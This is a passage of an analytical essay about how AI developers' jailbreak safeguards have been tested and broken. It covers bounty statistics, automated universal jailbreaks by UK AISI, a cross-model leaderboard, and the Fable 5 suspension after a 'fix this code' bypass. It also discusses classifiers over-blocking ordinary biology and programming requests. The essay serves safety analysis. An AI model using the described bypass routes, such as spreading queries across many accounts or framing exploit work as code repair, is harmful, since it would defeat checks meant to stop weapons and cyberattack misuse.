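In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it moved the participants to a new programme on that model. Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four successive systems. Red-teamers attacked each system with eight CBRN questions. In their study, an attack is a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to at least six of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as a helpful-only model's answer.

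| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The four complete successes against the oldest system took 27 hours each on average, about half the average in the public challenge. When Anthropic summarised the history of its first classifiers in January 2026, it mentioned only the one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty.

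The final system needs much less computing power because a probe does most of the screening. The probe is a very small classifier that uses signals the model has already produced while working on its answer. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that examines the question and answer together. The system then combines both scores to determine whether to block the exchange. According to Anthropic, this screening adds about 1% to the computing required.

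The two parts also tend to make different mistakes. On earlier jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and the larger classifier than between the scores of two ordinary classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This is good evidence that developers can choose layers whose mistakes overlap less, even when they train both layers on the same kind of data.

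Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No single jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions, so Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak. But the same paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions. The vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would arguably count under that definition.

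The numbers are also too small to establish how much better the final system is. At the oldest system's rate of four complete successes in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.14 on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.14, or about 32%. Likewise, the oldest system would have shown at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time. These calculations treat all attempts as alike, but Anthropic had replaced half the questions and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks before testing the last two systems. The final system may well be the strongest, but the bounty is only modest evidence of that.

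Bounty hunters are not the most capable attackers either. They found no complete jailbreak of the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, but safeguards on later models still over-blocked biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

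By then Anthropic was running another set of bounties, on its biological-weapons classifiers, from April to September 2026. It also gave the bounties' eight questions to an automated red-teaming system and tested it against three generations of classifiers, for 24 comparisons. Anthropic reported in October that the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

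Anthropic compared the results question by question, so the results do not show that the system found universal jailbreaks. However, they make hours of expert work a less useful measure of safety, because an attacker with a similar system could pay for computing time instead of acquiring that expertise. Anthropic can use the same system to find weaknesses, but it still has to fix them before someone else finds them.

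## Whether making jailbreaks costly protects enough: outside tests and the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's argument depends on universal jailbreaks staying too hard for most attackers to find. There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. Automation makes jailbreaks easier to find, an attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's, and a single successful use of a weapon could kill thousands of people.

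### Falling costs

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. Against the classifier that screened inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5, it cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries. Anthropic's top bounty of $45,000 was more than a hundred times the cost of running the attack on its classifiers.

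The $330 doesn't include most of the work of developing the attack, which took UK AISI months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop people with less skill and smaller budgets. But if somebody leaked a working version, other attackers could skip the development and pay little more than the running cost, which is why UK AISI kept the code and some of the details private.

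The number of queries the attack needs protects developers better than its price does. The attack set off many flags, and UK AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans. If the classifiers flagged only one query in ten and the developer closed each account after 20 flags, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts to get through 660,000 queries. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since improving a classifier that judges each request separately may not stop this kind of attack. Anthropic had played down its own offline monitoring that same month. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data to investigate jailbreaks.

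Jailbreaking by hand has become slower. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies said that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

Developers can also automate their own search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to look for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, an attacker could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%. That is a good result against one attack, but it is little evidence of protection against attacks that OpenAI's search did not find.

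### Choosing the weakest model

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared leading models from four companies. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

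| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one field. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore switch to another model. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest advanced model available.

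Google DeepMind's result is a problem for the argument because the company also relies on layered safeguards. Google might reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro needs less protection because it is less capable, which Google's framework allows. But the requests in the test concerned some of the most serious harms the framework covers.

The $14,000 figure is a minimum, not an estimate of the real cost. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and someone who kept trying might find a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. UK AISI's automated attack was adaptive, and such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

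According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

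The FAR.AI results for biology are also uncertain, because the automated grader missed about a third of the biology jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. The expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But at that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score only about 67%, below the 75% it needed to count.

Still, a cost difference of at least fiftyfold is too large to blame on grading. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and advise the other developers to add layers, such as monitors for a model's reasoning or internal signals. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review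 chaired by Yoshua Bengio, similarly says that jailbreaking has become harder and layers help, but that safeguards still have significant limitations.

The weakest model can change with each release. The security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it added to its index in August. Grok 4.7 High is third in a later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. This supports FAR.AI's view that weak developers can catch up using known methods.

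Anthropic responds to the problem of weaker rivals by arguing that each developer should be responsible for the risk it adds. It said that Fable 5's safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This standard is reasonable for one company, which can't fix its competitors' products. But saying that a model meets it is a much weaker claim than saying that serious misuse is hard, and the standard becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry gets more dangerous.

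### When one success is too many

Making attacks harder reduces how often they succeed, but some may still get through. If one attacker a year would otherwise build a biological weapon with a model's help, safeguards that make success ten times less likely would reduce this to one every ten years on average. Governments could use the extra time to prepare, but once a decade is still too often for an attack that could kill thousands.

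OpenAI responds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. Anthropic similarly says that a novice would need dozens of answers. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber material. At that rate, they would probably catch an attacker at least once in five answers, unless one jailbreak worked for all five.

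UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 came close to that, because they let the model carry out long hacking tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The chain argument is stronger for biological weapons, which also require laboratory work.

Developers also can't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful, though Anthropic's 2025 trial with novices suggested they might. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of the hacking tasks under OpenAI's best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Timm and colleagues cite other recent research in which this loss of ability disappears as models become more capable.

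OpenAI now accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to discover. That goal is much closer to Anthropic's promise of obstacles than to the "near perfection" that Johannes Heidecke called for in 2025. It is also more believable, but it leaves open how much time and effort is enough.

### The suspension of Fable 5

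The US government soon had to decide whether one reported jailbreak was enough to take a model off the market. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this "safety margin" before reaching anything dangerous.

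Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration.

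On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic defended its safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to use monitoring to catch those that worked. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

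Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although Anthropic was the company under suspicion and ran the tests itself.

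Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers got their results largely by asking Fable 5 to repair faulty code. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass" because defenders need this kind of help, and that trying to block it would only make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

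The difficulty with this defence, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’*, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process. Anthropic's rules also weaken its claim that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. Its guidance, published after the model's return, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. By that standard, the one exploit looks like a real failure of the safeguards, even if weaker models could have written it.

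The government gave several reasons for acting. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the warning, the government had given no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a security threat. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official's argument is serious because a new hole in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, even if the first person to exploit it gains little.

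Other concerns probably contributed to the decision. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their discussions about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had also pushed for export controls before Fable 5 was released, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The order is therefore weak evidence that the government considers any narrow jailbreak a reason to withdraw a model.

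At one point officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. The tests by UK AISI and FAR.AI suggest that no developer could meet that demand. The government eventually accepted less and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

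Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they let someone outside the company test the safeguards before release.

The new classifier wrongly flags more ordinary programming requests, much as Moussouris had predicted. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The classifier made the model safer by the government's measure, but it may have made users less secure if they could no longer get help fixing their software.

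### A severity scale for jailbreaks

To help settle disputes like this one, Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. It combines scores on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
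- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if even a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. This approach is better than looking only for universal jailbreaks.

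But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak scores 0, no matter how easy it is to find and use. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored 0. Anthropic, whose best model had just been suspended for over two weeks, therefore helped write a test under which the incident would barely have counted. Its partners have a similar interest, since several of them also develop or sell AI models.

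The test may still be sound, since developers know a great deal about jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published the draft, asked for criticism and taken advice from the government. But the scores depend heavily on who decides which tools an attacker "already has". In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew about it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A low score makes sense when defenders have caught up, but less so when the attacker's other tool is another company's poorly protected model. One company's weak safeguards would then make jailbreaks of everyone else's models look harmless. An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the comparison tools and doing the scoring.

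The scale also covers only cyberattacks and would need changes to cover biological weapons. It gives the highest marks for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, whereas Anthropic's 2025 case was mainly about stopping novices.
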